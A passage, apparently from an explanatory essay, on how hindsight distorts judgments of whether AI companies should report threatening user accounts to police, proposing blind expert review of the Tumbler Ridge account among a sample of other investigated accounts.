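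Apparent successes are just as hard to interpret. When the police detain someone after a report and no attack follows, they may have stopped a killer or arrested a person who was venting. The Anthropic analyst dismissed the bomb threat partly because no attack had occurred, which was known only after the deadline had passed. If reports were judged by such outcomes, every report of a harmless person would look like a mistake, even if the threat had been convincing when reviewers read it.

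OpenAI could reduce the effect of hindsight by having independent experts reassess old cases without knowing how they ended. It would mix the June 2025 record of the Tumbler Ridge account with a random sample of other accounts its staff had investigated, remove identifying details, and ask the experts which ones they would have reported. If they consistently chose the Tumbler Ridge account and few others, the original decision would look clearly wrong. If they chose hundreds of accounts, or disagreed about most of them, the company would have a better idea of how many people it would have to report to catch one like this.
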